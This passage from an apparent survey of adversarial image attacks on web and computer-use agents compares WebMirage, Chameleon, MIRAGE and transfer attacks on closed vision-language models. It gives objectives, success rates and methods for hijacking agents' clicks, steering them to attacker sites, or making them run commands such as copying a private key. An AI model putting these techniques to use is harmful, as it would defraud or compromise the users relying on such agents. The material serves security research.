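The failure to transfer between models also weakens one of their arguments about risk. They point out that if these agents had hundreds of millions of users, an attack that succeeded one time in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers. That holds if failures are spread randomly among users, but a failure to transfer protects everyone who uses a model the attacker didn't optimise for. The estimate therefore depends on how many people run agents on the open models the attacker chose.

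### Are attacks computed on screenshots impractical?

Wang and colleagues present WebInject as the practical alternative to attacks that optimise perturbations on screenshots, among which they include the patch attack. They argue that these attacks ignore the conversion between page and screenshot, which is why the attack success rate fell to 0% in their comparison.

Part of this is unfair to the patch attack. The attacker puts a picture where an agent's screen will show it, without editing any screenshot, and limits the perturbation to that picture and to whole-number pixel values. *Attacking Multimodal OS Agents with Malicious Image Patches* (Aichberger and colleagues, 2025), the earlier version that Wang and colleagues cite, already placed patches in wallpapers and social media posts.

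Aichberger and colleagues account for the steps from the screenshot to the model's output, but not for those from the uploaded file to the screenshot. They assume that the attacker's picture appears on the agent's screen with the same colour values and at the same size. In the test with a partly finished task, they added the patch to the screenshots after the agent had reached the site. Their success rates are therefore for patches unaltered by colour conversion, browser scaling or the compression a social media site might apply.

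Whether colour conversion matters depends on the agent's computer. A change to Chromium's colour code made the browser's automated tests ignore the monitor's colour profile and always use sRGB, the standard colour space of the web. Chromium also has a switch that makes it treat every monitor as having one chosen profile, and some published settings for browser automation turn it on to make rendering reproducible. Mozilla notes in a bug report that Firefox's automated screenshots would no longer be in sRGB on a display with a different profile, and the developers forced them back to sRGB.

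An agent in a browser set up this way would see ordinary web images with their colours more or less unchanged, so the colour problem, the main obstacle that WebInject solves, would mostly disappear. An agent that takes screenshots of a user's own desktop could still face it. The wallpaper attack targets this kind of agent, so the problem is more relevant to that attack than to the other case Aichberger and colleagues tested.

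Wang and colleagues' 0% result doesn't measure the patch attack either. One of their five models, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, was also the main target in the patch experiments, but Wang and colleagues computed perturbations for whole pages with a budget of 16/255, tested them on an LG monitor by default, and normally aimed for a click at one coordinate instead of a short program. A patch optimised on many screens may tolerate small colour shifts better than a perturbation made for one screen, though neither group tested this.

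A patch attacker could also optimise through several monitors' colour conversions at once, as WebInject does. WebInject's success rate fell only slightly when it targeted five monitors, which suggests this is feasible. Browser scaling would be harder to plan for, because someone who uploads a picture has to guess the size at which each agent will see it. WebInject avoids this problem by changing pixels after the browser has scaled everything.

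Practicality also depends on who the attacker is. An ordinary seller can't use WebInject, however well it handles colour, and the owner of a malicious site can use it only against agents that visit the site. Measuring how well the patch attack works outside stored screenshots would require uploading the patches, rendering them in real browsers under several colour profiles and scale factors, and running the agents on the resulting screenshots.

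## Keeping an uploaded image effective when the page around it changes

A seller who uploads a product photo controls its pixels but not the page around it. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows the results of searching for "Apple" on the Chinese shopping site JD.com in two separate sessions. The same product photo appears in both, but in a different position and beside different products, banners and text. To stay effective, a perturbation fitted to a screenshot of one page must also work on the other.

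### How position, neighbours and labels break a perturbation

Moving a photo changes what the vision encoder receives, even if the photo's pixels stay the same. The encoder cuts the screenshot into squares, often 14 pixels wide, on a grid that starts at the screenshot's corner. If the photo moves 7 pixels to the right, each square covers half of one old square and half of the next. PGD fitted the perturbation to the old squares, so the new ones contain combinations of pixel changes that it never optimised. Moving the photo by 14 pixels keeps the squares intact, but the model also encodes each square's position in the screenshot, so its output for the same square still changes.

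The content around an uploaded image can change its effect because the language model's attention calculation gives each part of the input a weight, and the weights add up to 1. A bright banner, or a product that fits the user's request better, can take weight away from the attacker's photo. This may be why the patches that Aichberger and colleagues fitted to a single screenshot failed on every other screenshot, even though the patches stayed in the same place.

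The label causes a different kind of failure, because the agent's software renumbers the elements on every page. Suppose the attacker's lamp has the label 21 in the screenshot used for PGD, and the attacker finds a perturbation that makes the model output a click on 21. On another visit, the site ranks the lamp lower and its label is 34. If the perturbation still works, the model outputs 21 and the browser clicks a competitor's lamp.

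Attackers can handle changes in an image's position and neighbours by optimising it over many versions of the page, as Aichberger and colleagues did with 12 screenshots. If the labels also change, the method needs a further adjustment, because the output the attacker wants differs from one version to the next.

### Chameleon: simulated pages and an attention loss

Chameleon, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, uses a newly generated page at every optimisation step, so it needs a way to produce many realistic pages with little compute.

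They gave GPT-4o the code of a real site and had it replace content such as product titles, prices and posts with placeholders while keeping the layout and styling. They rendered the result, told the model about any leftover content or altered layout, and repeated this for several rounds. Each site needs only one template. They also collected an average of more than 5,000 real items per site, such as product images with their titles and prices.

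At each of the 5,000 steps, the software fills the template with random items and the attacker's image, renders a screenshot, and records which pixels belong to that image. Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, writes a plausible user request for the page. The software adds a random history of up to ten earlier actions, then PGD updates the perturbation once.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at attention maps, which show how much weight the model gives to each part of the screenshot. The weight was concentrated on the attacker's image in a successful attack and spread across the page in an unsuccessful one. They therefore added a second term to the objective:

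minimise −log p(y | page, request, history) + 0.3 × A_out / A_in.

Here y is the output the attacker wants, A_in is the average attention per piece of the attacker's image while the model writes its reply, and A_out is the same average for the rest of the screenshot. If A_out is 0.0002 and A_in is 0.001, the ratio A_out/A_in is 0.2. Doubling A_in halves the ratio if A_out stays the same. Because both are averages per piece, a small image can score as well as a large one.

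The attacker's goal was to make the agent output a command that opens a particular web address. An attack counted as successful only if the output matched the command exactly. Even an extra space or a "www" made it a failure, so the results probably understate the risk. The perturbation budget was 32/255, twice the level that earlier work generally treats as hard to see.

Zhang and colleagues tested four open models on 1,200 simulated pages for each of six sites: Amazon, Taobao, RedNote, Bilibili, NetEase Cloud Music and QQ Music. They compared Chameleon with PGD on the image alone and with their own version of Aichberger and colleagues' patch attack, which used 12 hand-made screenshots per image.

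| Agent's model | ASR of PGD on the image alone | ASR of the patch attack | ASR of Chameleon | Chameleon's range across sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-7B | 3.9% | 5.8% | 26.2% | 8.1–41.6% |
| OS-Atlas-7B | 5.3% | 6.8% | 32.6% | 23.7–43.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 4.6% | 8.6% | 16.6% | 9.4–25.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.4% | 11.1% | 50.1% | 32.1–76.6% |

The patch attack did far better in its original tests, where it succeeded every time on new requests and screens at temperature 0. In those tests, the patch never moved and covered about one-seventh of the screenshot. The difference in results is good evidence that the fixed position made the attack look more robust than it was, although the models, the budget and the target output also differed.

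The comparison favours Chameleon because the same generator produced its training pages and the test pages, though with different images and requests. The two baselines had no access to that generator. A real attacker could build such a generator, so the advantage is legitimate, but it would shrink if the site changed its design after the upload.

The variety of pages contributed more to the attack's success than the attention term. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the simulated pages with 100 screenshots collected by hand, the average attack success rate fell from 32.6% to 16.7% on OS-Atlas and from 50.1% to 34.0% on LLaVA. Dropping only the attention term reduced it to 28.0% on OS-Atlas and 42.6% on LLaVA.

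They also had an agent based on UI-TARS operate a browser on a local copy of NetEase Cloud Music, with the task of opening the first recommended playlist. The agent did so when the page held the original image, but went straight to the attacker's promotional site when the page held the perturbed one. This single demonstration shows that the attack can work in a running agent, but not how often. Perturbations also transferred to some extent among Qwen2-VL, UI-TARS and OS-Atlas (the last two are versions of Qwen2-VL with further training). The success rate between LLaVA and any of these models was 0%.

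A web address is a convenient target for this method because it stays the same wherever the image appears. A seller who wants the agent to pick their product needs it to click that product's label, which changes with the page.

### WebMirage: rebuilding the labels with the page

Han and colleagues designed their attack, WebMirage, for that seller. Several items on the page could satisfy the user's request, and the attacker wants the agent to choose theirs.

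WebMirage starts by finding interchangeable positions on the page. It groups elements that play the same role, such as "product item", and have nearly the same width and height. In a grid of search results, every product card belongs to one group, and the site could put the attacker's product in any card's position. Han and colleagues assigned the roles by hand, once per website.

At each optimisation step, the software then:

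1. puts the attacker's image in one of these positions at random;
2. fills the other positions with random images of the same kind, for example other products, rooms or profile photos;
3. rebuilds the screenshot and the agent's list of labelled elements to match;
4. looks up which label the attacker's item now has, and makes that label the target.

The objective is

minimise E[ −log p(y_k | page(k, z, x + δ), q_k) ], subject to −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε.

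E is the average over positions k and sets of neighbours z. q_k is the rest of the model's input, including the rebuilt list, and y_k is a reply that names the label at position k.

If the lamp is labeled 21 on one page and 34 on the next, the target output changes from 21 to 34. The perturbation therefore can't encode a fixed number. It has to make the model select the lamp and read its label from the current page.

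WebMirage varies the page only within the group of interchangeable positions. Headers, menus and everything else stay the same, on the assumption that competing items matter most to the agent's choice.

### Optimising only the tokens that reach the browser

Only a small part of a model's reply reaches the browser. For SeeAct, one of the agents Han and colleagues attacked, that part is a label, an action such as a click, and any value to type.

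Optimising the image until the model produces a complete, pre-written reply wastes most of the effort. The loss is an average over all the tokens in the reply, so if only 10 of 88 tokens matter, nearly 90% of the loss comes from text that the agent's code discards. The image has to make the model produce one particular explanation word for word, when almost any explanation would do. A low loss also doesn't guarantee the right click, because the label could be the only wrong token of the 88.

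Han and colleagues used CodeQL, a tool that analyses source code, to trace which parts of the reply reach the browser. They then computed the loss only over those tokens:

loss = −(1/K) Σ log p(token j | page, earlier tokens of the reply), summed over the K tokens that reach the browser.

They compared this with optimising the full reply, keeping everything else the same, including the rebuilt labels. An epoch in the table is one pass through the optimisation data, and each run lasted at most 1,500 epochs.

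| Agent | Tokens in the loss, full reply → browser tokens only | ASR, full reply → browser tokens only | Epochs, full reply → browser tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 59 → 16 | 74.5% → 90.0% | 1,500 → 500 |
| WebVoyager | 65 → 6 | 63.5% → 85.4% | 1,500 → 750 |
| VisualWebArena agent, screenshot with tree | 125 → 8 | 70.8% → 96.2% | 1,500 → 245 |
| VisualWebArena agent, labelled screenshot | 103 → 8 | 72.6% → 95.8% | 1,500 → 270 |
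| Mean | 88.0 → 9.5 | 70.4% → 91.9% | 1,500 → 441 |

None of the full-reply runs had converged when they reached the limit. More computation might therefore close some of the 21-percentage-point gap, but an attacker would need several times as much for each image.

*AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often attacks that succeed in the model's output also take effect on the computer. The study trained patches of 700 by 500 pixels, with a budget of about 32/255, to make computer-use agents run a terminal command, and kept each patch at the same place on the page in training and testing. The 600 cases, on five open models, had goals such as copying a private key or stopping a service. The model's output contained the full target text in 84.5% of cases, but the agent's software recognised it as the intended action in only 47.0%, and the intended change to the computer happened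 in 20.3%. Counting only matching text would have given a success rate about four times as high as the rate of actual changes to the computer.

### How Han and colleagues tested WebMirage

The evaluation has 2,250 tasks. Of these, 1,710 are on 13 public websites: five shops (including Amazon and Walmart), two accommodation sites, five tutoring sites and Care.com, where people look for carers and babysitters. The other 540 are on VisualWebArena's shopping site. All the agents used open models. On the public sites, SeeAct and WebVoyager each ran with five models of roughly 4 to 34 billion parameters. The VisualWebArena agents used a sixth model, CogVLM.

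Han and colleagues kept only tasks that the agent completed without an attack and in which it chose an item other than the attacker's, so each success means the image changed the agent's decision. The success rates apply to agents already viewing a page with the attacker's item, and don't measure how often an agent would reach such a page.

In the tests on public sites, the agent visited the real site while a controlled browser replaced one existing image with the attacker's version, so nothing was uploaded. This protected real shoppers, but it also skipped any compression that the site applies to uploads. In the defence tests, JPEG compression at a common quality setting cut the average attack success rate from 91.9% to 75.2%.

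They compared WebMirage with three earlier attacks, which they had to adapt because none aimed at a click on a labelled item:

- EIA is a text injection that tries to get private data typed into the wrong field. Han and colleagues kept its style of urgent warning, changed the instruction to one about clicking the attacker's item, and added it to the item's text in the page code.
- Wu and colleagues' captioner attack carried over directly to the VisualWebArena agents, which use the captioner BLIP-2. SeeAct and WebVoyager have no captioner, so there the image had to make the model's own reasoning name the attacker's item as the best match.
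- Chameleon had to produce a click on one fixed label, the one the attacker's item had on a reference page, in place of the command to open a web address.

All the image attacks had a perturbation budget of 16/255. In the table below, the first figure is the ASR, and the figure in brackets is how often the agent chose the attacker's item when it was visible but irrelevant to the request.

| Agent | EIA | Captioner attack | Chameleon | WebMirage |
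|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 6.2% (7.3%) | 14.5% (5.0%) | 16.7% (2.8%) | 90.0% (1.8%) |
| WebVoyager | 5.0% (12.3%) | 15.6% (10.6%) | 17.9% (5.1%) | 85.4% (3.0%) |
| VisualWebArena agent, screenshot with tree | 9.6% (10.4%) | 8.9% (7.2%) | 18.4% (2.5%) | 96.2% (2.8%) |
| VisualWebArena agent, labelled screenshot | 4.8% (5.1%) | 9.3% (5.9%) | 16.6% (1.0%) | 95.8% (2.1%) |

WebMirage is clearly the strongest attack on this goal, and it rarely triggers when the user wants something else. The size of its lead over Chameleon is harder to interpret. Han and colleagues attribute Chameleon's low rate to its fixed label and to optimising the whole reply. But WebMirage still reached 70.4% when it optimised the whole reply, so target length can't account for most of the gap. The fixed label probably accounts for more, and Chameleon has one only because of the adaptation. Chameleon also had half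 the budget that Zhang and colleagues gave it. The table is good evidence that a fixed label is a poor target for clicks, but weaker evidence of how well Chameleon performs its intended task.

### Results on layouts the attack had not seen

The success rates above are for pages where the attacker's item had the same position and neighbours as in the optimisation. Han and colleagues also tested pages where the item had moved to another interchangeable position or had different competitors. The table gives averages over the five models, with the rate on seen layouts first.

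| Type of site | WebMirage | Chameleon | Captioner attack (adapted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shops | 94% → 91% | 18% → 6% | 15% → 1% |
| Accommodation | 94% → 91% | 19% → 9% | 16% → 3% |
| Tutoring | 91% → 88% | 18% → 8% | 16% → 1% |
| Home services | 74% → 68% | 10% → 3% | 9% → 0% |

When the page around the image changes, the adapted captioner attack, which optimises on a single screenshot, loses nearly all of its success rate. Chameleon starts with a low success rate and loses at least half of it. WebMirage loses three to six percentage points.

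Han and colleagues measured the effects of position and neighbouring items separately, using 420 shopping tasks with exactly four suitable items on the page. With the position fixed, WebMirage's attack success rate fell from 97.4% with one unfamiliar neighbour to 91.4% with three. With the neighbours fixed, it fell more, from 96.8% with no change of position to 85.6% with three shifts. When both varied, it was 80.0% at three shifts.

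The wording of the request mattered little. Thirty rewrites of each request, with the same goal, lowered the average ASR from 94.1% to 89.8%.

Han and colleagues also ran SeeAct from the user's request to the final purchase or booking. It chose the attacker's item in 90.0% of runs and completed the transaction in 86.9%. The 265 runs that failed after the agent clicked the attacker's item usually did so because of a pop-up, a login page or a page that didn't load. The agent strayed from the item in only 25 of them. An agent that has picked the wrong product evidently has little reason to reconsider, since the later pages all describe that product.

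These results all come from white-box attacks. The perturbations transferred well only to close relatives of the model they were computed on.

### Thumbnail size and perturbation budget

Home services had the lowest success rates in every test. Listings on Care.com have smaller photos in a denser layout, and users there often ask about things a photo doesn't show, such as a babysitter's experience.

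To isolate the effect of image size, Han and colleagues built pages with four images of equal size, one of them the attacker's, and optimised a separate perturbation for each size. The mean attack success rate over the five models was 62.8% when the attacker's image covered 2% of the screenshot, 85.3% at 5% and 97.4% at 10%. Because each colour value may change only by a limited amount, a smaller image gives the attacker less total influence.

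A square image covering 2% of a 1,280 by 720 pixel screenshot is about 136 pixels wide, a plausible size for a thumbnail in a list of search results. One covering 10% is about 304 pixels wide, closer to the main photo on a product page. Aichberger and colleagues' patches covered more than 10%, so their success rates come from the easier end of this range. A seller whose image is a thumbnail in a crowded list faces the harder end, where the attack still worked in more than half of cases.

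A larger budget also helps the attacker, though it makes the change more visible. On the shopping tasks, the mean ASR was 73.2% at 8/255, 93.8% at 16/255 and 98.9% at 32/255, so the first doubling added about 21 points and the second about five. Han and colleagues didn't vary size and budget together, so the success rate for a small thumbnail at 8/255 is unknown, but it is presumably well below 62.8%.

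### MIRAGE: repainting the image with a diffusion model

In *MIRAGE* (unrelated to WebMirage), Dai, Ma and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who supplies one picture of about 300 by 300 pixels, such as an advertisement or a merchant's photo, on an otherwise trustworthy site. They use the model's gradients to compute changes to this picture, but only some of the changes are a pixel perturbation with a budget.

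The method relies mostly on a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Dai and colleagues add a moderate amount of noise to the original picture and let the diffusion model remove it over 30 steps. At each step, they adjust the partly denoised picture along the gradient of the agent model's loss, so that the result looks natural but makes the agent more likely to take the attacker's chosen action. A second term in the objective pushes the picture away from what the diffusion model would normally produce, which helps the search escape dead ends. They repeat the process up to five times.

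On top of the repainting, they add an ordinary perturbation of up to 16/255 to the darkest 30% of the picture's pixels, where people are less likely to notice it. This limit does not apply to the repainting, which can change a colour value by more.

MIRAGE was tested on 163 tasks from Mind2Web, a set of tasks on real websites. In these tests, SeeAct works in two stages. The model first describes its next action in words, then matches the description to an element in the page code. MIRAGE controlled both stages in 70.2% of cases with Llama-3.2-11B, 90.4% with LLaVA-1.6, 95.6% with Qwen2.5-VL and 97.2% with Phi-4. With LLaVA, the full method controlled the first stage in 95.7% of cases, compared with 73.6% for the dark-pixel perturbation without the repainting.

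Thirty people compared pairs of screenshots, one altered by MIRAGE and one by another attack, and picked the one that looked malicious. They picked MIRAGE's in 22 of 300 comparisons. The other attacks included visible text and pop-ups, so the test shows that MIRAGE is less conspicuous than those attacks, but not whether people would notice it beside an unaltered page. Dai and colleagues say it can be visible on plain, light backgrounds, which are common in product photos.

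MIRAGE avoids the label problem in the first stage because its target is a description, such as clicking a button with a particular name, and the name stays the same when the site reorders its results. It has no comparable protection against layout changes, because the algorithm optimises the picture for one screenshot and one request. Dai and colleagues report that performance drops when the agent uses a different screen resolution, without saying by how much, and suggest adding random resizing and cropping to the optimisation. The attack was also less effective on closed models, where pictures computed on LLaVA succeeded in 8.4% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 13.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

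They also expect MIRAGE to work on agents that read labelled screenshots if the attacker knows roughly how the labels are laid out, but they didn't test this. Han and colleagues' results suggest that rough knowledge would be enough only if the optimisation also varied the labels.

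## Transfer from open image encoders to closed models on single images

Chameleon and WebMirage need the victim model's weights, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their main models. An attacker targeting a closed model has to compute the perturbation on an open surrogate model and rely on it transferring to the target.

Researchers have mostly measured this kind of transfer on single images. They perturb one picture, ask the closed model to describe it, and check whether the description fits a different picture that the attacker chose. Because these tests involve no web page or clicking, they show how easily an attacker can change a closed model's interpretation of an image, which is only a first step towards changing what an agent does.

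### Why a perturbation computed on one model can work on another

One reason attacks transfer is that models share parts. Many open vision-language models use a ready-made encoder such as CLIP. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* that models built this way may inherit the encoder's weaknesses. (An MLLM, or multimodal large language model, is a vision-language model that writes text.) The makers of closed models keep their architectures secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the transfer comes from shared encoders.

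Separately trained encoders also learn similar representations. CLIP-style encoders learn from pictures and captions collected from the web, and training moves each picture's embedding towards its caption's embedding. Two encoders trained this way on overlapping data will both place photos of markets close together and far from photos of lamps.

*One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured the resemblance between two image encoders by running 1,000 captioned photos through both and comparing which photos each treated as alike. A large CLIP encoder and the encoder of InternVL-3.5, an open vision-language model, resembled each other most in layers shortly before the last one. If two encoders group photos alike, a change that moves a lamp photo towards the market photos in one will often do the same in the other. Measuring the resemblance requires access to both encoders,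 so for closed models it is inferred from the fact that attacks transfer.

Making a model err is much easier than making it give an answer the attacker chose. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) used an old image classifier, ResNet-50, as the surrogate and tried only to stop models from recognising the main object in 100 photos. The best version of the attack succeeded on 61% of photos with Claude 3.5 and 57% with GPT-4o when the models were asked whether each photo showed its true object.

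Targeted attacks with one surrogate do far worse. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran M-Attack, a well-known targeted method, with one CLIP encoder as the surrogate. It succeeded in 1% or 2% of cases on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. These models are newer than Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o, so the comparison is loose, but the gap is very large.

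An untargeted perturbation can make a model misread a photo of a lamp by pushing the image away from "lamp" in any direction. A targeted perturbation, which makes the model see something specific such as a market, has to push in one particular direction, and that direction has to work on both the surrogate and the victim. Only targeted errors are of much use to a seller, since an agent that fails to recognise a product has no reason to buy it.

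### Matching the embedding of a target picture

The attacker chooses a target picture that shows what the victim should see, then perturbs the original photo until open encoders give the two pictures similar embeddings. The white-box attacks described earlier maximise the probability of a particular reply. This method involves no reply at all, and usually no language model. Its common core is

maximise (1/M) Σ_m E_{A,B}[ cos( f_m(A(x + δ)), f_m(B(x_t)) ) ], subject to −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε.

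Here x is the original photo, x_t is the target picture, and f_m(·) is the embedding from the m-th of M surrogate encoders. A and B are random crops, each resized to fit the encoder, and E is the average over many such crops. cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way and about 0 when they are unrelated.

Without a target picture, the optimisation could stop at any error rather than the one the attacker wants. Some attackers also guide it with text. O-Attack (Nie et al.) pulls the photo towards captions of the target picture and pushes it away from captions of the original.

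Averaging the similarity over several encoders stops the perturbation from exploiting a quirk of one of them. For example, a change that raises the similarity by 0.3 on one encoder and lowers it by 0.05 on two others has an average gain of about 0.07, while a change that raises it by 0.15 on all three has an average gain of 0.15. The second change has the higher average and is also more likely to work on an encoder the attacker can't see. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, M-Attack's success rate rose from 1–2% with one CLIP encoder to between 23% and 49% with three, depending on the victim.

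Random crops prevent the perturbation from depending on one arrangement of pixels. Each step compares a different piece of the photo with a different piece of the target, so every part of the photo must contain some of the target's content at several sizes. This is the main idea of M-Attack, which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*.

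The formula leaves out gradient smoothing, which happens in the update step. Many of these attacks use momentum, so each step follows a running sum of past gradients, and a direction that appears in only one step soon fades. When Yuan and colleagues removed momentum from their FRA-Attack, its average success rate on three closed models fell from 60% to 38%.

FRA-Attack also filters the gradient by frequency. Low frequencies are changes spread over large areas of the picture, and high frequencies are changes between neighbouring pixels. According to earlier work that Yuan and colleagues cite, noise specific to the surrogate is mostly in the high frequencies. The attack therefore multiplies each frequency component by (1 − d)^1.5, where d runs from 0 for the lowest frequency to 1 for the highest. A component halfway up the scale keeps about 35% of its strength. The filter added 5.5 percentage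 points on GPT-5.4 and about four on Claude Opus 4.6, but the attack did slightly better without it on Gemini 3 Flash.

Recent methods differ mainly in which features they match and where they change the photo:

- Jia and colleagues' method, IAU-FOA, also sorts the embeddings of individual image patches into ten groups and matches the groups between the two pictures. During optimisation it varies the photo's brightness, from a quarter to four times the original, and its colour balance. Without the patch matching, the average success rate on six closed models fell from 85.5% to 69.2%. Without the brightness and colour changes, it fell to 67.5%.
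- PRAF-Attack, by Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment*, starts with a coarse version of the target picture and sharpens it in stages. It also matches intermediate layers of the encoders, choosing layers whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the final layer's. Leaving out the intermediate layers lowered the average rate on five models from 81.4% to 62.8%.
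- VISTA, by Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, covers parts of the photo, asks a vision-language model to describe what is left, and spends more of the perturbation budget on the parts that affect the description most. One version puts these questions to an open model. Another puts them to the victim itself, using 121 queries per picture. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, the success rate of the querying version fell from 70% to 19% without this step.

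These comparisons used only 100 pairs of pictures for each model, so differences of a few points mean little. PRAF-Attack needs little compute, about 109 seconds per picture on one graphics card.

### How a caption becomes a success rate

For each pair, the victim model captions the perturbed picture and the target picture separately. A judge, often GPT-4o, rates the similarity of the two captions from 0 to 1. In the PRAF-Attack tests, Wang and colleagues instructed the judge to focus on the main subject and ignore differences in wording and fine detail. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of pairs whose similarity score reaches a threshold.

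Most of the 2026 papers set the threshold at 0.5. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy use 0.3, as does *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The threshold greatly affects the reported success rate. M-Attack's success rate on GPT-4o was 91.2% in Lu and colleagues' tests at 0.3 and 68.1% in the PRAF-Attack tests at 0.5, although both groups used images from the same two public collections.

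The judge seems fairly reliable, since people who checked 300 of Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's cases agreed with it 93.7% of the time. But agreement at a low threshold only confirms that the captions have something important in common. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also count how many of three keywords for the target picture the victim's caption mentions or implies. The querying version of VISTA had a 97% success rate on GPT-5, but only 39% of the captions matched at least two keywords and 22% matched all three.

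A success in these studies therefore often means that the model identified roughly the kind of scene the attacker intended. That might be enough to make a chair pass for a sofa, but it's much less clear that it would make one sofa pass for a particular model of sofa, which is closer to what a dishonest seller needs.

### Results on closed models

The title of the M-Attack paper includes a claimed success rate of over 90% on GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. The table gives 2026 results for attacks that have a perturbation budget of 16/255 and don't query the victim model while computing the perturbation. In every row, success means that the victim's caption resembles the target image's caption, not that the victim took an action.

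| Attack | Threshold | OpenAI model | Google model | Anthropic model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One perturbation for many photos, Lu and colleagues (January) | 0.3 | GPT-4o: 61.7% | Gemini 2.0: 56.7% | Claude: 15.9% |
| FRA-Attack, Yuan and colleagues (May) | 0.5 | GPT-5.4: 44.5% | Gemini 3 Flash: 50.8% | Claude Opus 4.6: 76.8% |
| PRAF-Attack, Wang and colleagues (May) | 0.5 | GPT-5.4: 60.8% | Gemini 3.1: 70.2% | Claude 4.6: 69.2%; Claude 4.7: 76.5% |
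| O-Attack, Nie and colleagues (September) | 0.5 | GPT-5.4: 77.2% | Gemini 3.1: 80.9% | Claude 4.6: 81.6% |
| VISTA, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (October) | 0.3 | GPT-5: 93% | Gemini 3.5 Flash: 81% | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 64% |
| IAU-FOA, Jia and colleagues (October) | 0.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 61.4% | Gemini 3.7 Flash: 81.2% | Claude Opus 5: 75.6% |

GPT-5.4 is the best model for comparing the attacks, because four of the papers tested it with the same budget and threshold, and all four re-ran M-Attack on it. M-Attack's success rates were 21.9%, 23.0%, 23.4% and 29.1%, which suggests that the four set-ups were about equally hard. The new attacks reached 44.5% (FRA-Attack), 60.8% (PRAF-Attack), 67.2% (IAU-FOA) and 77.2% (O-Attack). Testing with M-Attack alone would have made GPT-5.4 look fairly resistant. Each of these rates is a lower bound on what a determined attacker could do.

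The papers report very different success rates for M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Jia and colleagues report 42.5% and Yuan and colleagues 42.1%, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 9%, even though their looser threshold should produce a higher figure. They used 100 pairs instead of 1,000, but chance can't explain a gap that large. They also used different surrogates, and the wording of the captioning request may also have mattered. VISTA's large lead over M-Attack on Claude comes from their tests, where M-Attack does unusually badly, so the lead could be much smaller elsewhere.

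Jia and colleagues tuned several of IAU-FOA's settings on the same six closed models they used for their main results. An attacker who never queries the victim couldn't do this, so the 75.0% average on those models is probably a little high. In August 2026 they ran a fairer test on five newer models that had played no part in the tuning, and the average was 66.7%. Rates on the three GPT-5.6 models were between 55.7% and 61.4%, compared with 25% to 32% for the strongest earlier attacks.

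Newer models aren't consistently harder to fool. IAU-FOA's success rate fell from 69.6% on GPT-5.5 to about 60% on the GPT-5.6 models, and from 82.2% on Claude Opus 4.8 to 75.6% on Claude Opus 5, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. PRAF-Attack did better on Claude 4.7 than on Claude 4.6.

Letting the model reason before it answers doesn't protect it much either. FRA-Attack's success rate changed by less than three percentage points on GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash when reasoning was on. O-Attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts the model's perception before reasoning begins, so the model reasons from a misperceived image.

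Halving the usual perturbation budget makes attacks much weaker but far from harmless. O-Attack's average success rate over six commercial models was 81.4% at the usual 16/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255.

Outside researchers obtained all these figures by querying the models through their public interfaces, and the newest models covered are those in the August test. Only the companies can measure how often a white-box attack on their own encoder succeeds, and the papers give no such figures from them. Comparing that rate with the transfer rates would show how much of a closed model's resistance comes from the secrecy of its weights.

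### One perturbation for many photos

Most of these attacks compute a new perturbation for every photo. For each target picture, Lu and colleagues instead looked for a single perturbation that works on any photo, so that a seller could compute it once and add it to a whole catalogue. For each of 100 targets, they optimised the perturbation on 20 photos and tested it on 30 others.

A perturbation made for one photo rarely works on another. M-Attack's perturbations succeeded on about 3% of unseen photos, even at the loose threshold of 0.3, and some of those successes may be chance resemblances between captions. Lu and colleagues' method reached 61.7% on GPT-4o and 56.7% on Gemini 2.0 but only 15.9% on Claude. On GPT-4o, the success rate on unseen photos rose from 9% with two photos used in optimisation to 27% with five and 42.3% with ten.

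With more photos, the perturbation can't depend on a shadow or texture found in only one of them. The method also compares each photo with several views of the target at every step, which makes the gradient less noisy. It starts from a perturbation already trained on many targets. After 50 more passes of optimisation, it reaches 54.7% on GPT-4o, compared with 25.0% from a blank start.

### Image jailbreaks that fail to transfer

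The results on captions seem to conflict with an earlier finding about jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) used a collection of more than 40 models and optimised images to make open models answer harmful requests. The images worked on the models used to optimise them, even when there were several, but had little or no effect on other models, including those with the same vision encoder or language model.

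They found partial transfer only between models with identical starting weights and slightly different training data, and between versions of a single model saved at different points in its training. They could improve transfer to a particular model by attacking a larger set of models very similar to it, but an attacker has no such set for GPT-5.4 or Claude.

These findings are compatible because the two kinds of attack depend on different abilities of the victim model. An attack on captions only has to change the image embedding, and the victim's language model then correctly describes what the embedding represents. Every vision-language model learns to describe a market when given an embedding of one, so the attack relies on an ability that all the victims share.

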